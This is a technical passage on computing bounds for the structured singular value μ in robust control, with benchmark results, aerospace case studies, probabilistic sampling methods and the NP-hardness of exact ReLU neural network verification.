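A determinant of 10⁻⁷ is not exactly zero, and real μ can jump when M changes slightly. But Seiler and colleagues show that if the gain is γ, a complex change of size 1/γ in one entry of I − MΔ makes the matrix exactly singular. They ran the search until the gain reached 10¹², so the change needed is only 10⁻¹², and engineering models are not accurate to twelve digits.

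Random matrices are a poor test of such methods because the power iteration does well on most of them. Seiler and colleagues therefore also tested the methods on 500 mixed problems built to be hard and to have μ = 1. The gain-based method did much better than the power iteration on these, and its results worsened only gradually as the number of real unknowns rose from 2 to 12.

### Moving the poles

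The methods described so far fix a frequency and then look for Δ. Pole-moving methods instead start from the poles of the nominal loop, which all have negative real parts, and change the unknowns until one pole reaches the imaginary axis. The point where it reaches the axis gives the frequency.

Moving the poles to the imaginary axis removes the danger of missing a peak between two grid points. The grid of 40 frequencies missed the peak for the mass on a spring with damping 1 + δ. The poles of that system have real part −(1 + δ)/2 and reach the axis at ±j when δ = −1, so a pole-moving method finds the margin and the critical frequency together.

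With several unknowns, small changes shift a pole by, to first order, a weighted sum of those changes. Finding the smallest errors that move the pole to the imaginary axis is then a linear program, which the method solves again after every step because the weights change. Ferreres and Biannic published the most successful version in 2001. To get a good starting point, they add a little complex uncertainty to each real unknown, which usually makes the power iteration converge, and run it at a few frequencies. They then remove the complex uncertainty and solve the linear programs from that starting point.

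### Eight methods on 36 systems

Until about 2014, many of these algorithms had been tried only by their inventors. ONERA then ran eight of them on the same problems. *A detailed comparative analysis of all practical algorithms to compute lower bounds* (Roos and Biannic, 2015) presents the comparison, and *Systems Modeling Analysis and Control (SMAC) Toolbox* (Roos, Lesprier and Biannic, 2015) gives the numbers along with matching upper bounds.

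The 36 test systems include aircraft, missiles, satellites, a helicopter, a hard disk drive, a car's steering and a biochemical network. They have between 2 and 70 states, and Δ has up to 507 rows. In 29 systems all the unknowns are real, and in the other seven some or all are complex. Of the three methods not yet described, two use general-purpose optimisation programs to minimize the size of Δ while requiring I − MΔ to be singular. The third, the geometrical method, samples random points on the surface of a box of errors. It enlarges the box until the real and imaginary parts of the determinant of I − MΔ take all four combinations of signs, then narrows down the region where both could be zero.

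For each method, the table shows the average shortfall from the best lower bound that any method found, and the mean run time per system. The run times for real unknowns exclude the biochemical network, which took far longer than the other systems.

| Method | Real unknowns: shortfall | Time | Some or all complex: shortfall | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power iteration | 44.1% | 1.7 s | 0.1% | 1.1 s |
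| Gain-based | 11.9% | 27 s | not compared | |
| Pole moving, linear programs | 0.9% | 0.9 s | not applicable | |
| Pole moving, quadratic programs | 18.8% | 1.0 s | 16.6% | 0.9 s |
| Pole moving, nonlinear optimisation | 9.0% | 23 s | 57.1% | 141 s |
| Nonlinear optimisation, frequency grid | 11.1% | 449 s | 0.3% | 2,649 s |
| Nonsmooth optimisation, frequency intervals | 9.4% | 124 s | 7.9% | 250 s |
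| Geometrical | 24.4% | 749 s | not applicable | |

The power iteration is the best method when there are complex blocks but the worst when there are none. For real unknowns, Ferreres and Biannic's method was the fastest and the most accurate, finding the best bound in 26 of the 29 systems.

For the hard disk drive, one of the three exceptions, the pole-moving method found a lower bound of 0.988. Roos and colleagues started the gain-based method and a random search from that result and reached 1.214, so an error 82 percent of the specified size is enough to destabilize the drive. The first search alone would have suggested that the drive just tolerates the specified errors. A lower bound below 1 doesn't prove that, because the search may have missed a worse error.

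### How far apart the bounds are

Roos and colleagues also computed a (D,G)-scaling upper bound for each system, using a method that covers every frequency, not just those on a grid. For the seven systems with complex blocks, the average gap between the bounds was 0.39 percent. Six of these systems had equal bounds, to the precision shown, and the seventh, a four-tank laboratory plant, had a gap of 2.7 percent.

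For the 29 real problems, the average gap was 12.7 percent. The bounds met in 19 systems, while one system, a space launcher, had a gap of 216 percent. Without the launcher, the average would be about 5.5 percent. More parameters did not necessarily mean a larger gap. A flexible aircraft and a telescope, each with 20 real parameters, had no gap, while a textbook example with two parameters, each appearing twice, had a gap of 41 percent.

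In 1991, *µ analysis with real parametric uncertainty* reported trials on large collections of matrices. The bounds were often accurate enough for engineering purposes, but not in a significant number of mixed cases. For complex blocks without repetition, its authors knew of no example with a large gap. They also stated a theorem that partly explains the inaccurate cases. If M is real and no real unknown is repeated, the G term cannot improve the upper bound, so the bound is no better than if all the unknowns were complex.

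### Splitting the box

When the upper and lower bounds do not meet, either could be loose. Branch and bound can show which by cutting the box of possible errors into smaller boxes and bounding each one separately.

The matrix with rows (0, 1) and (j, 0) and two real unknowns, for which μ is 0 but the (D,G) bound is 1, shows how much a few cuts can achieve. Let the errors range from −R to R and cut this square into four according to the signs of δ1 and δ2. In the square where both are positive, write δ1 = c + cε1 and δ2 = c + cε2, where c = R/2 and the new unknowns ε1 and ε2 lie between −1 and 1. The loop seen by ε1 and ε2 has the matrix

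N = c/(1 − jc²) times the matrix with rows (jc, 1) and (j, jc).

Now apply the (D,G) test to N, with α = 1, X = I and G = c²/(1 + c²)·I. The expression that has to be negative definite works out to

N*N + j(GN − N*G) − I = −I/(1 + c²),

which is negative definite for every c. This square contains no destabilizing errors, however large R is, and by symmetry neither do the other three. Four boxes thus prove what the single box could not.

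*Parallel Branch and Bound Algorithm for Computing Maximal Structured Singular Value* (Chen and Zhou, 2002) describes the general procedure, which Newlin and Young developed. The program keeps a list of boxes, each with its own upper and lower bound. It takes the box with the highest upper bound and halves it along its longest edge. It then discards every box whose upper bound is below the best lower bound found in any box, because the maximum cannot be in a discarded box. It repeats this until the highest upper bound and the best lower bound are close enough.

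For purely real problems, cutting the parameter box finely enough makes the gap as small as desired. But the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of parameters, as NP-hardness suggests. Halving the range of each of 20 parameters once gives more than a million boxes. The method therefore depends on discarding most boxes early, which requires good bounds. The 1991 paper notes that branch and bound with crude bounds seems to take exponential time even on typical problems.

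Roos and colleagues applied it to the ten real systems whose bounds did not meet. Six of them show the range of results:

| System | Lower bound | Upper bound | Upper bound after splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook example, 2 parameters | 1.711 | 2.413 | 1.711 |
| Rigid aircraft, 14 parameters | 0.184 | 0.228 | 0.184 |
| Drive-by-wire car, 9 parameters | 0.997 | 1.088 | 0.997 |
| Fighter aircraft, 10 parameters | 1.667 | 2.224 | 1.700 |
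| Launcher, 28 parameters | 0.862 | 2.724 | 0.948 |
| Biochemical network, 13 parameters | 753.1 | 894.4 | 754.0 |

In nine of the ten systems, the upper bound came down to within 2 percent of the lower bound, so the lower bounds had been nearly exact and the upper bounds loose. In the tenth, the launcher, the bounds still differ by 10 percent. Its original upper bound was at least 2.87 times too high, the largest error in the set. Across all 29 systems, the average gap fell to 0.42 percent, although ONERA's web page on the same benchmark gives 0.95 percent.

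Splitting also made it possible to prove that the car and launcher loops tolerate the specified errors. Before splitting, their upper bounds were above 1, which was too high to prove this.

The standard algorithm can be slow. With a tolerance of 10 percent, it needed about ten hours for the biochemical network, and Roos and colleagues list its run time for the launcher as infinite. They made two changes to speed it up. Once the program has proved a box safe at some frequencies, it no longer checks those frequencies for the smaller boxes cut from it. It also cuts along the parameter to which μ is most sensitive, instead of along the longest edge. With both changes, the network took 25 minutes and the launcher 15. With a tolerance of 2 percent, the run time for the car fell from 30 minutes to under two.

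Chen and Zhou save time by treating many frequencies together. Only the peak of μ matters, so a high lower bound at one frequency can eliminate boxes at all the others. In their example, with two real parameters and 1,500 frequencies, the program found the peak value of 0.842 to within 1 percent without subdividing any boxes, although the bounds were far apart at most frequencies.

### The same block three times

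Some recent problems in fluid dynamics involve a kind of uncertainty that the standard software does not handle. When a fluid flows between a fixed plate and a moving one, small disturbances either die out or grow into turbulence. In the equations for a disturbance, the disturbance's velocity multiplies the gradients of all three velocity components. Researchers treat that velocity as an unknown matrix, so the same full block appears three times in Δ. MATLAB's toolbox allows repeated scalars but not repeated full blocks, and earlier studies replaced the three copies with three independent blocks.

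Mushtaq, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Structured Singular Value of a Repeated Complex Full-Block Uncertainty*, extended both bounds to the true structure. They computed them for 4,500 combinations of wavelengths along and across the flow, at 50 frequencies each. The average gap was 3.8 percent and the largest was 9.3 percent, partly because the program stopped improving the upper bound once it was within 5 percent of the lower one. With independent blocks, the average gap was only 0.46 percent, but those bounds are for a different uncertainty structure. They had a sharp peak of sensitivity at one combination of wavelengths, which disappeared with the true structure.

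Computing the bounds also took longer with the correct structure, about four hours for the upper bounds and 22 minutes for the lower bounds, compared with two and four minutes for independent blocks.

In one case the repeated block has an exact solution, which shows why the repetition matters. Let M have rank one, M = ab*, and cut a and b into pieces a1, a2, a3 and b1, b2, b3, one for each copy of the block Δ1. Then

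det(I − MΔ) = 1 − trace(Δ1Z), where Z = a1b1* + a2b2* + a3b3*.

The smallest Δ1 that makes this zero has size one divided by the sum of the singular values of Z, so μ equals that sum. The D-scaling bound also equals this sum. The sum is the smallest possible product of the lengths of X and Y (the square roots of the sums of their squared entries) over all ways of writing Z as XY*, and the allowed scalings come arbitrarily close to it. If the three blocks were independent, μ would be |a1||b1| + |a2||b2| + |a3||b3|, which can be much larger. For example, if the three terms of Z cancel, the true μ is 0 because the effects of Δ1 through its three copies cancel too.

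For matrices of higher rank, Mushtaq and colleagues could not tell how much of the remaining gap came from the D-scaling bound and how much from the two algorithms. They raised the possibility that the bound is always exact for this structure but did not settle the question.

### Measuring μ without a model

The power iteration uses M only to multiply vectors, and a physical system can do that multiplication. Guerrero, Lakshminarayanan and Rojas (2025), in *Data-Driven Estimation of Structured Singular Values*, feed b into the system as an input signal and record the output, which gives Mb at all frequencies at once. Multiplying by M* is harder because it requires playing signals backwards in time and, for a system with n inputs and n outputs, n² separate runs in every round.

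In noise-free simulations with up to three blocks, the method usually converged in 15 to 30 rounds and often matched MATLAB's lower bound, especially when the blocks were full. It did badly with a single repeated scalar block. It matched MATLAB's bound less often on random matrices with more than five rows.

Noise is a more serious problem. The method produces two estimates of μ, one from each multiplication. In a test where MATLAB gave 3.483, the two estimates were 3.483 and 3.486 without noise. When Guerrero and colleagues added noise with a variance of one millionth to the outputs, the estimates rose to 3.90 and 4.14, and with a variance of 0.01 they reached 65 and 126. These estimates are no longer lower bounds, because a destabilizing uncertainty of the corresponding size may not exist. A growing difference between the two is at least a sign of error.

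## What do engineers accept when the bounds do not meet?

Branch and bound can take hours and doesn't always close the gap, so engineers often have to decide before the bounds meet.

### Reading the two numbers

Suppose the weights allow every parameter an error of 10 percent, and the software finds that the peak of μ lies between 1.10 and 1.25. The loop then tolerates all errors smaller than 1/1.25 of the allowed size, or 8 percent. The destabilizing errors behind the lower bound reach 1/1.10 of the allowed size, or about 9.1 percent. Since these errors are within the 10 percent allowed, the loop fails its specification, and a tighter upper bound would not change that.

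The bounds leave only errors between 8 and 9.1 percent undecided. This range matters if the engineer hopes to solve the problem by measuring the parameters more accurately. Measurements accurate to just under 8 percent are certainly enough, but the engineer needs better bounds to know whether 8.5 percent is.

Bounds of 0.95 and 1.05 are more awkward, because they don't settle whether the design meets the specification. The engineer can use more computing time, redesign the controller, narrow the parameter ranges or accept a proof that covers 95 percent of the stated range. Accepting the smaller range is often reasonable because the ranges are themselves estimates, and an engineer who puts the uncertainty in a friction coefficient at 10 percent can rarely justify that figure over 9.5 percent.

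### A launcher with both bounds above 1

Vega, a European rocket for small satellites, is unstable in the atmosphere because the air pushes on it ahead of its centre of gravity, so the controller has to keep swivelling the nozzle to correct its attitude. *Structured singular-value analysis of the Vega launcher in atmospheric flight* (Simplício, Bennani and colleagues, 2016) computed μ for the first 110 seconds of flight, using the controller settings from a June 2015 mission.

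The model includes the rocket's rigid motion and four bending modes of its body. About twenty quantities are uncertain. For example, the thrust may be 10 percent below or 15 percent above its nominal value, and the delay in the nozzle commands may be off by 40 percent either way. Many of the uncertain quantities appear several times in Δ, so it has 79 rows.

The rocket's mass and speed change throughout the flight, so Simplício and colleagues froze the model at a series of moments and computed the bounds at each. At 60 seconds, when the aerodynamic forces are strong, both bounds exceeded 1 near 1.3 radians per second. The errors behind the lower bound made physical sense, because they increased the aerodynamic force that turns the rocket over and reduced the thrust that corrects it. None of 10,000 random samples at the same moment degraded the loop as much as these errors did.

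Simplício and colleagues called the result unacceptable for a launch vehicle and referred it to a review of Vega's stability requirements. However, the evidence for a real failure is weaker than the two bounds suggest. To get good lower bounds, they had added a complex part of up to 5 percent to the uncertainties, which physical masses and thrusts do not have. When they put the worst combination into the model, the loop kept a gain margin of 2.1 decibels, meaning that its gain could still change by a factor of about 1.27, whereas the margin would be zero at the exact edge of instability. They attributed the difference to numerical inaccuracy, but the complex part may also have contributed. Vega's rules require only 0.5 decibels under off-nominal conditions, so even this combination meets that requirement.

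They also tested worst-case combinations for performance in a detailed nonlinear simulator. The aerodynamic load peaked outside the safety envelope at around Mach 3, although they described such combinations as extremely unlikely.

### A satellite with room to spare

A large gap between the bounds matters little if the system is far from its limits. In *Towards New V&V in AOCS/GNC for Industrial Efficiency*, Martin, Winkler and Belien analysed the attitude control of the weather satellite MetOp-SG at Airbus. The model has 20 uncertainties, and Δ has 72 rows. Sixteen of those rows represent the angle of the solar array, which can take any value.

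They first estimated how much each uncertainty affects each requirement by changing one uncertainty at a time from 50 random starting points. For each requirement, at most six of the 20 uncertainties accounted for 90 percent of the effect, so they computed μ with only those. A local search then varied all 20, starting from the worst combination of the selected uncertainties.

To express the results in the units of the requirements, the engineers used a variant called skewed μ, which let the physical errors range over their full stated limits and increased only an artificial error in the loop's gain. Around one axis, the gain margin fell from 11.3 to 9.5 decibels, still well above the required 6. The worst pointing error rose from 3.83 to 3.88 arcseconds, against a limit of 61.88. In 1,000 simulations of the full nonlinear model, the pointing error always stayed below this worst case.

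These figures don't prove robustness for all 20 uncertainties. An upper bound computed with six of them assumes the other 14 are at their nominal values, and a local search can miss a worse combination. The engineers could accept this because the pointing error was one-sixteenth of the limit.

Sometimes the software returns no useful upper bound. *Satellite Dynamics Toolbox Library* (2023) describes a satellite for which neither MATLAB nor ONERA's toolbox could produce one for the full set of uncertainties. The analysts instead fixed one parameter at each of 72 values and bounded μ for each. The guarantee holds only at those values, and extending it to the values between them requires assuming that μ is no higher there.

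Engineers can also apply a pessimistic bound repeatedly, moving the nominal point each time. Jang, Van Tassell and colleagues did this for NASA's Ares-I rocket in *Evaluation of Ares-I Control System Robustness to Uncertain Aerodynamics and Flex Dynamics*, treating real parameters as complex. Suppose a loop fails when a parameter error is 3, or when it is 1 ± j, which a real parameter cannot be. Starting from zero, complex μ guarantees safety only up to 1.41, the distance to 1 ± j. Starting again from 1.41 extends the guarantee to 2.50, and a third start reaches 3, the true limit. The repetition takes time, and on Ares-I the μ analysis took longer than random sampling.

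### Designing a controller with the upper bound

An engineer whose loop fails the test needs a better controller. The ideal controller K would make the peak of μ as small as possible, but even deciding whether some K brings the peak below 1 is NP-hard, as Toker and Özbay proved. Engineers minimize the D-scaling bound instead:

minimize, over K and D, the peak over ω of ‖D(ω) M(K, jω) D(ω)⁻¹‖.

D–K iteration alternates between the two unknowns:

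1. Keep D fixed and find the K that makes the peak norm smallest. This is a standard problem in H∞ control, the branch of control theory that minimizes worst-case gains, and efficient methods solve it to any accuracy.
2. Keep K fixed and find the best D at each frequency, which is the convex problem behind the upper bound.
3. Fit a stable transfer function to these values of D, so that it can become part of the model in the next round, and return to the first step.

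Apart from errors in the fit, no step raises the bound, but the iteration may stop before it reaches the best pair. For example, adjusting x and y in turn to minimize |x − y| + 0.1|x| makes no progress from x = y = 1. Changing either number alone makes the sum larger, so it stays at 0.1, although x = y = 0 would give 0. The control problem is also not convex in K and D together, so different starting points can lead to different controllers.

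If the iteration ends with a bound of 1.1, the engineer doesn't know whether a better controller exists. Even the best pair of controller and D may not minimize μ, because the bound also protects against errors that change over time. The controller also gains the states of the fitted D, so engineers usually simplify it and then have to recompute the bounds for the simplified version.

In *Design Examples Using µ-Synthesis*, Doyle, Lenz and Packard (1986) used μ to analyze and design the Space Shuttle's lateral control during re-entry. They considered it a fairly standard flight-control problem apart from the poorly known aerodynamics.

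### Peaks between the grid points

An upper bound can be correct at every frequency the software checks while the grid misses the peak, as happened with the 40-frequency grid for the mass on a spring with damping 1 + δ. ONERA points out that the grid has to contain the critical frequency, which engineers usually don't know.

The remedy is to certify whole intervals of frequencies. Once the software has found a D that brings the norm below a level β at one frequency, it keeps this D and computes how far the guarantee extends. The norm can cross β only at a frequency ω for which jω is an eigenvalue of a Hamiltonian matrix that the software builds from the equations of the loop and β. One eigenvalue computation therefore gives every crossing.

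For M(jω) = 1/(1 + jω) and β = 0.5, the Hamiltonian matrix has rows (−1, 2) and (−2, 1). Its eigenvalues are ±1.73j, so the norm of M equals 0.5 at only one positive frequency, 1.73. At ω = 3 the norm is 0.32, and this single test proves that it stays below 0.5 at all frequencies above 1.73. The software repeats the procedure at frequencies not yet covered until the intervals cover the whole range.

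On the mass and spring, this method cannot miss the peak. Let t = (1 − ω²)/ω, which is zero at the critical frequency ω = 1. With X = 1, the (D,G) condition for a level β becomes

1 + 2Gt < β²(1 + t²).

For β = 0.5, G = 5 satisfies the condition at the grid point ω = 1.06 and at every frequency above 1.038, and G = −5 satisfies it at every frequency below 0.963. A larger |G| narrows the gap between these ranges but never closes it, because the left side of the condition is 1 at t = 0 for every G. The software therefore has to raise β to 1, where G = 0 covers the entire range. The guaranteed margin is then 1, the true value.

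Another approach treats the frequency as one more real unknown, so that a single μ computation covers a whole interval of frequencies. But the new unknown appears in Δ once for each state of the system, so for the 70-state telescope in ONERA's collection, Δ would gain 70 rows.

Launcher analysis has a similar problem with time. Biertümpfel (2023) notes that a μ analysis applies only to a launcher frozen at one moment of flight and assumes that moment lasts forever. Checking many closely spaced moments doesn't prove robustness for the whole flight, because the frozen models leave out the effects of the launcher's dynamics changing over time.

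### Two kinds of pessimism

Engineers who call μ analysis too conservative may mean that the upper bound lies above μ. Better algorithms, or splitting the parameter box, can reduce that error. These engineers may also mean that the worst case is too unlikely to matter, an objection that even an exact value of μ would not answer.

Balas, Seiler and Packard accept that worst-case analysis may be conservative when the worst errors are unlikely to occur together (*Analysis of an UAV flight control system using probabilistic μ*). Lötzsch, Burgin and colleagues cite a finding that a controller designed for the worst case can have a higher overall risk of instability than one designed with probabilities (*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis of Satellite Attitude Control Using Polynomial Chaos*, 2026).

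The box of errors can also contain physically impossible combinations. *Worst-case search in constrained uncertainty space for robust H-infinity synthesis* (2025) gives the example of a satellite with two large flexible solar panels, for which some parameter combinations violate a mass constraint. Standard robust control tools cannot exclude such combinations. Similarly, the Vega model treats thrust and dynamic pressure as independent, although they are physically related.

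### Random sampling with a stated confidence

The probabilistic alternative estimates the share of possible systems that fail, but gives no guarantee that covers every error. Roberto Tempo, Giuseppe Calafiore and Fabrizio Dabbene helped develop it into a general theory. The engineer chooses a probability distribution for the errors, draws N combinations at random and records the worst performance among them.

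Take the worst 1 percent of all possible systems. A random draw misses this group with probability 0.99, and N independent draws all miss it with probability 0.99ᴺ. If at least one draw falls in the group, then at most 1 percent of all systems perform worse than the worst sample. For a general fraction ε and an accepted risk η of being wrong, the number of samples needed is

N ≥ ln(1/η) / ln(1/(1 − ε)).

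With ε = η = 0.01 the formula gives 459 samples, and with both at 0.001 it gives 6,905. Researchers call it the log-over-log bound. Estimating the probability of failure itself to within ±ε takes more samples. The Chernoff bound requires

N ≥ ln(2/η) / (2ε²),

which is 26,492 when ε and η are both 0.01. *Randomized and robust methods for uncertain systems using R-RoMulOC* (2016) describes software that uses both formulas and applies it to the DEMETER satellite.

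Neither formula depends on the number of unknown parameters, so 459 samples are enough whether there are five or five hundred. This doesn't contradict the theorems on μ, because the sampling result allows a small share of systems to be worse than the worst one sampled. Sampling also works on a complete nonlinear simulator, while μ needs a linear model. For the 10,000 samples of the Vega model, the first formula gives 99 percent confidence that at most 0.046 percent of random combinations are worse than the worst sample.

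### The failure that 100,000 samples missed

In *A new step towards the integration of probabilistic µ*, Roos, Biannic and Evain (2022) compared sampling with μ on a satellite with sloshing fuel and flexible solar panels. The model has 17 uncertain parameters. Their software guaranteed stability for variations up to 11.34 percent, so they studied pointing performance for variations up to 11 percent. They measured performance by the peak gain from a disturbance torque to the pointing error, which was 0.0101 for the nominal satellite.

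Computing 100,000 random samples took 1,300 seconds, and the worst had a gain of 0.0111, so the uncertainty seemed almost harmless. A lower-bound search related to μ took nine seconds and found a combination with a gain of 0.0289. The gain peaked at 2.35 radians per second, far from the frequencies of the sloshing and bending modes, so the analysts had no reason to look there. Under a sinusoidal disturbance at that frequency, the pointing error was about 15 times that of the worst sample.

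The sampling guarantee was correct. With 100,000 samples, it gives 99 percent confidence that at most 0.0046 percent of systems are worse than the worst sample. The search found a combination that belongs to a group smaller than that 0.0046 percent.

Roos and colleagues then estimated how likely the problem was, using probabilistic μ analysis. The method splits the box of errors as branch and bound does, and sorts the pieces into those where the requirement certainly holds, those where it certainly fails and those left undecided. Adding up the probabilities of the pieces in each group gives guaranteed bounds on the probability of failure.

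They ran it for frequencies between 2 and 3 radians per second, where the sampling had missed the peak. With uniformly distributed errors, the gain stayed below its nominal peak of 0.0101 with at least 99.999 percent probability. The run took about 100 seconds and left the other 0.001 percent undecided.

The bound on the probability depends on the assumed distribution of the errors. When Roos and colleagues replaced the uniform distribution with a normal one of variance 0.2, on a scale where the errors range from −1 to 1, the bound fell from 0.001 percent to 0.0000018 percent, more than 500 times lower. They concluded that engineers who know the parameters this well need not reject the controller because of the rare case, but that others should redesign it or measure the parameters better. The safety argument therefore depends on the choice of distribution, which engineers cannot check by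 sampling or by computing μ. For a rocket or satellite built only a few times, there may be little data to support that choice.

For a long time, such methods could handle only four or five unknowns. By 2022, ONERA's program could analyse a hard disk drive with 23 unknowns in about 19 seconds, leaving 1 percent of the probability undecided. Roos and colleagues attribute this to cutting the box along the most influential unknowns. A system with eight equally influential unknowns can be harder to analyse than one with 20 unknowns, only four of which matter.

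### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Monte Carlo simulation, the repeated testing of randomly drawn systems, is still the industry standard, according to Lötzsch and colleagues. Martin and colleagues wrote that robustness analysis had existed for decades but had not become part of the default industrial process. When engineers do use μ, they usually use it in addition to the simulations. At the French space agency CNES, Evain, Casati and colleagues (2023) used μ and probabilistic μ for the MicroCarb satellite in preliminary validation, before the Monte Carlo campaign. Engineers can also use a worst case from μ to decide where to concentrate the samples, as Simplício and colleagues proposed for Vega.

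The European Space Agency project *Enhanced probabilistic tools to improve verification and validation of space control systems* (2021) responded to the concern that simulations can miss rare but critical combinations.

Other work aims to compute the statistics faster. Lötzsch and colleagues approximate a quantity such as the stability margin by a polynomial in the uncertain parameters, fitted to exact values at selected points, and sample the polynomial instead of the satellite model. On MetOp-SG with 11 uncertain parameters, this reproduced the Monte Carlo results almost perfectly in a twentieth to a thirtieth of the time. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis of Drag-Free Attitude Control System using Polynomial Chaos* (2025) reports a similar speedup for a model based on a space mission to detect gravitational waves.

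Lötzsch and colleagues chose the size of their comparison Monte Carlo run to estimate the mean to within 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. This takes 385 samples if the standard deviation is a tenth of the mean. A sample of that size is adequate for typical behaviour but gives almost no information about rare failures. A polynomial fitted at selected points can also miss a narrow peak between them.

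Kassarian, Sanfedino and colleagues (2025), in *Robust H2/H-infinity control under stochastic requirements*, treat performance and stability differently. For performance, they minimize the average over a chosen percentage of worst cases, such as the worst 5 percent, instead of the single worst case. This improves overall performance but allows some degradation in very rare cases. Their test satellite has 43 uncertain parameters.

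They still require stability for every allowed error. After each design, the program searches for an unstable combination, adds any it finds to a list and designs a new controller that stabilizes every combination on the list. The search can miss an unstable combination, so finding none does not prove stability. An upper bound on μ below 1 would prove it, but Kassarian and colleagues note that μ-based methods scale poorly with the number of parameters.

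## How hard is exact verification of a neural network?

Neural network verification checks whether any input in a stated range makes a network produce a forbidden output, much as robustness analysis checks whether any error in a stated range destabilises a loop. Exact verification is also NP-hard, but for a different reason.

### The network and the question

A neural network passes numbers through layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the total. Most verification research uses the rectified linear unit,

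ReLU(t) = max(t, 0),

which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Training chooses the weights and biases. Verification comes afterwards, when they are fixed and only the input can vary.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network has 300 ReLUs, receives the speed and course of the drone and of a nearby aircraft, and advises the drone to turn or to carry on. The paper proved, among other properties, that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

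Given a network N with one output, a range for each input and a threshold τ, the simplest verification problem is to decide whether the box defined by those ranges contains an input x with N(x) ≥ τ. If the forbidden behaviour is preferring one piece of advice to another, N can be the difference between their scores.

Exact verification would be easy without ReLUs. The output would be a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and setting each input to one end of its range, according to the sign of its weight, would give the maximum. Each ReLU puts a bend in this function, and enough bends can make the inputs act as yes-or-no choices.

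### From a logical formula to a network

The standard proof for networks starts from 3-SAT, as Fu's theorem on real μ does, but it needs no polynomial of degree six. Give each variable an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true, and for each clause let s be the same sum as in Fu's proof, in which a negated variable counts as 1 − x. The expression

1 − ReLU(1 − s)

is 0 when s is 0, rises with s, and stays at 1 once s reaches 1. For inputs of 0 and 1, it is therefore 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it fails.

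Fractions could cheat. With x1 = x2 = x3 = 1/3, the clause "x1 or x2 or x3" has s = 1 although no variable is true. The network therefore subtracts a penalty for each variable,

x − ReLU(2x − 1),

which equals x up to 1/2 and 1 − x after that. Between 0 and 1 it is zero only at the two ends.

Let N(x) be the sum of the clause terms minus the sum of the penalties, and let m be the number of clauses. No clause term exceeds 1 and no penalty is negative, so N(x) is at most m. It equals m exactly when every input is 0 or 1 and every clause holds. The network therefore reaches the threshold m somewhere in the box if and only if some assignment satisfies the formula.

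In the example with three inputs of 1/3, the clause term is 1 and the penalties add up to 1, so the output is 0. For the unsatisfiable formula "(x or x or x) and (not x or not x or not x)", the output has a maximum of 5/3, at x = 1/3 and x = 2/3, so it never reaches 2.

### The first proof and its repair

Katz and colleagues published the first version of this reduction in an appendix and concluded that the problem is NP-complete. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), Sälzer and Lange agreed with the conclusion but found two errors in the proof.

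The first error was in the penalty. For a small number ε, Katz and colleagues computed ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) and required the result to lie between 0 and ε. They believed that this forces x to within ε of 0 or 1. In fact every x from 0 to 1 passes the test, since the expression is 0 in the middle of the range. Their network would accept the unsatisfiable formula above at x = 1/2, where both clause terms are 1. Katz and colleagues corrected this in a later, extended version of their article. Sälzer and Lange replaced the test with

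ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2,

which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1.

The second error was in the proof of membership in NP. Katz and colleagues proposed the offending input as the short proof of a "yes", without showing that its numbers have a manageable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which ReLUs are on, meaning that they pass their input through, and which are off. Once this list is fixed, the whole network is linear, and a linear program can find an offending input or show that there is none. If a linear program with rational data has a solution, it has one of moderate length, which gives the missing bound on the digits.

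They then showed that the problem is still NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. For n variables and m clauses, their network has 2n + m hidden neurons, and its output differs from N(x) above only by a constant. A formula with 50 variables and 200 clauses takes 300 neurons, the same number as in each of the collision-avoidance networks. The problem also stays NP-hard if every weight and bias is one of three values (zero, one positive number and one negative number), though the construction for these networks uses more layers.

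### Finding a counterexample and proving that there is none

These NP-completeness results concern finding a counterexample. The opposite task, proving that every input in the box is safe, is coNP-complete, which means that its "no" answers have short proofs and that it is as hard as any problem of that kind. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) points out that complete verifiers such as Marabou and α,β-CROWN perform this second task. A complete verifier always gives the right answer if it runs long enough.

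A polynomial-time algorithm for either task would solve the other, because the two answers are opposites. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, but a proof of safety may have to go through an enormous number of cases. Unless NP equals coNP, which few experts believe, some safe networks have no short proof of safety.

The same asymmetry exists for μ, where a destabilizing uncertainty is quick to check but the upper bound from D-scaling may not be exact.

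Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) proved in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that the safety task is coNP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, over any set of inputs that contains an open region. A tiny box is therefore no easier in the worst case than a large one. This is because multiplying the input of a network without biases by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so if the output is positive anywhere, it is also positive arbitrarily close to zero.

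### Switches and products

Both kinds of hardness proof force a continuous unknown to choose between two values, but by different means. Maximum cut, the problem behind several of the μ proofs, makes the difference visible. In the μ construction, an edge between vertices i and j contributes (1 − xi·xj)/2, with the variables between −1 and 1. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives the network version. There the variables lie between 0 and 1, and the edge contributes

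ReLU(xi − xj) + ReLU(xj − xi) = |xi − xj|.

Again, the sum over all edges is largest at a corner of the box, where it equals the number of edges cut. The feedback loop computes whether two unknowns differ by multiplying them, while the network does so by switching between two linear formulas.

Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, verifying a network reduces to a linear program. For the structured singular value μ, fixing some of the parameters leaves a polynomial in the others, and checking the corners of the parameter box is enough only in special cases.

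If the weights are uncertain instead of the input, the output again contains products of unknowns. For example, a network without ReLUs might have its input fixed at 1, unknown weights u1, …, un in its first layer, a fixed weight matrix A in its second layer, and unknown weights v1, …, vn in its output layer. Its output is then vᵀAu. If each unknown weight can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the maximum output is the quantity r(A) from Foniok's proof, which gives the size of the largest cut in a graph. Verification with uncertain weights is therefore NP-hard even without ReLUs, although such a network is trivial to verify when only the input is uncertain.

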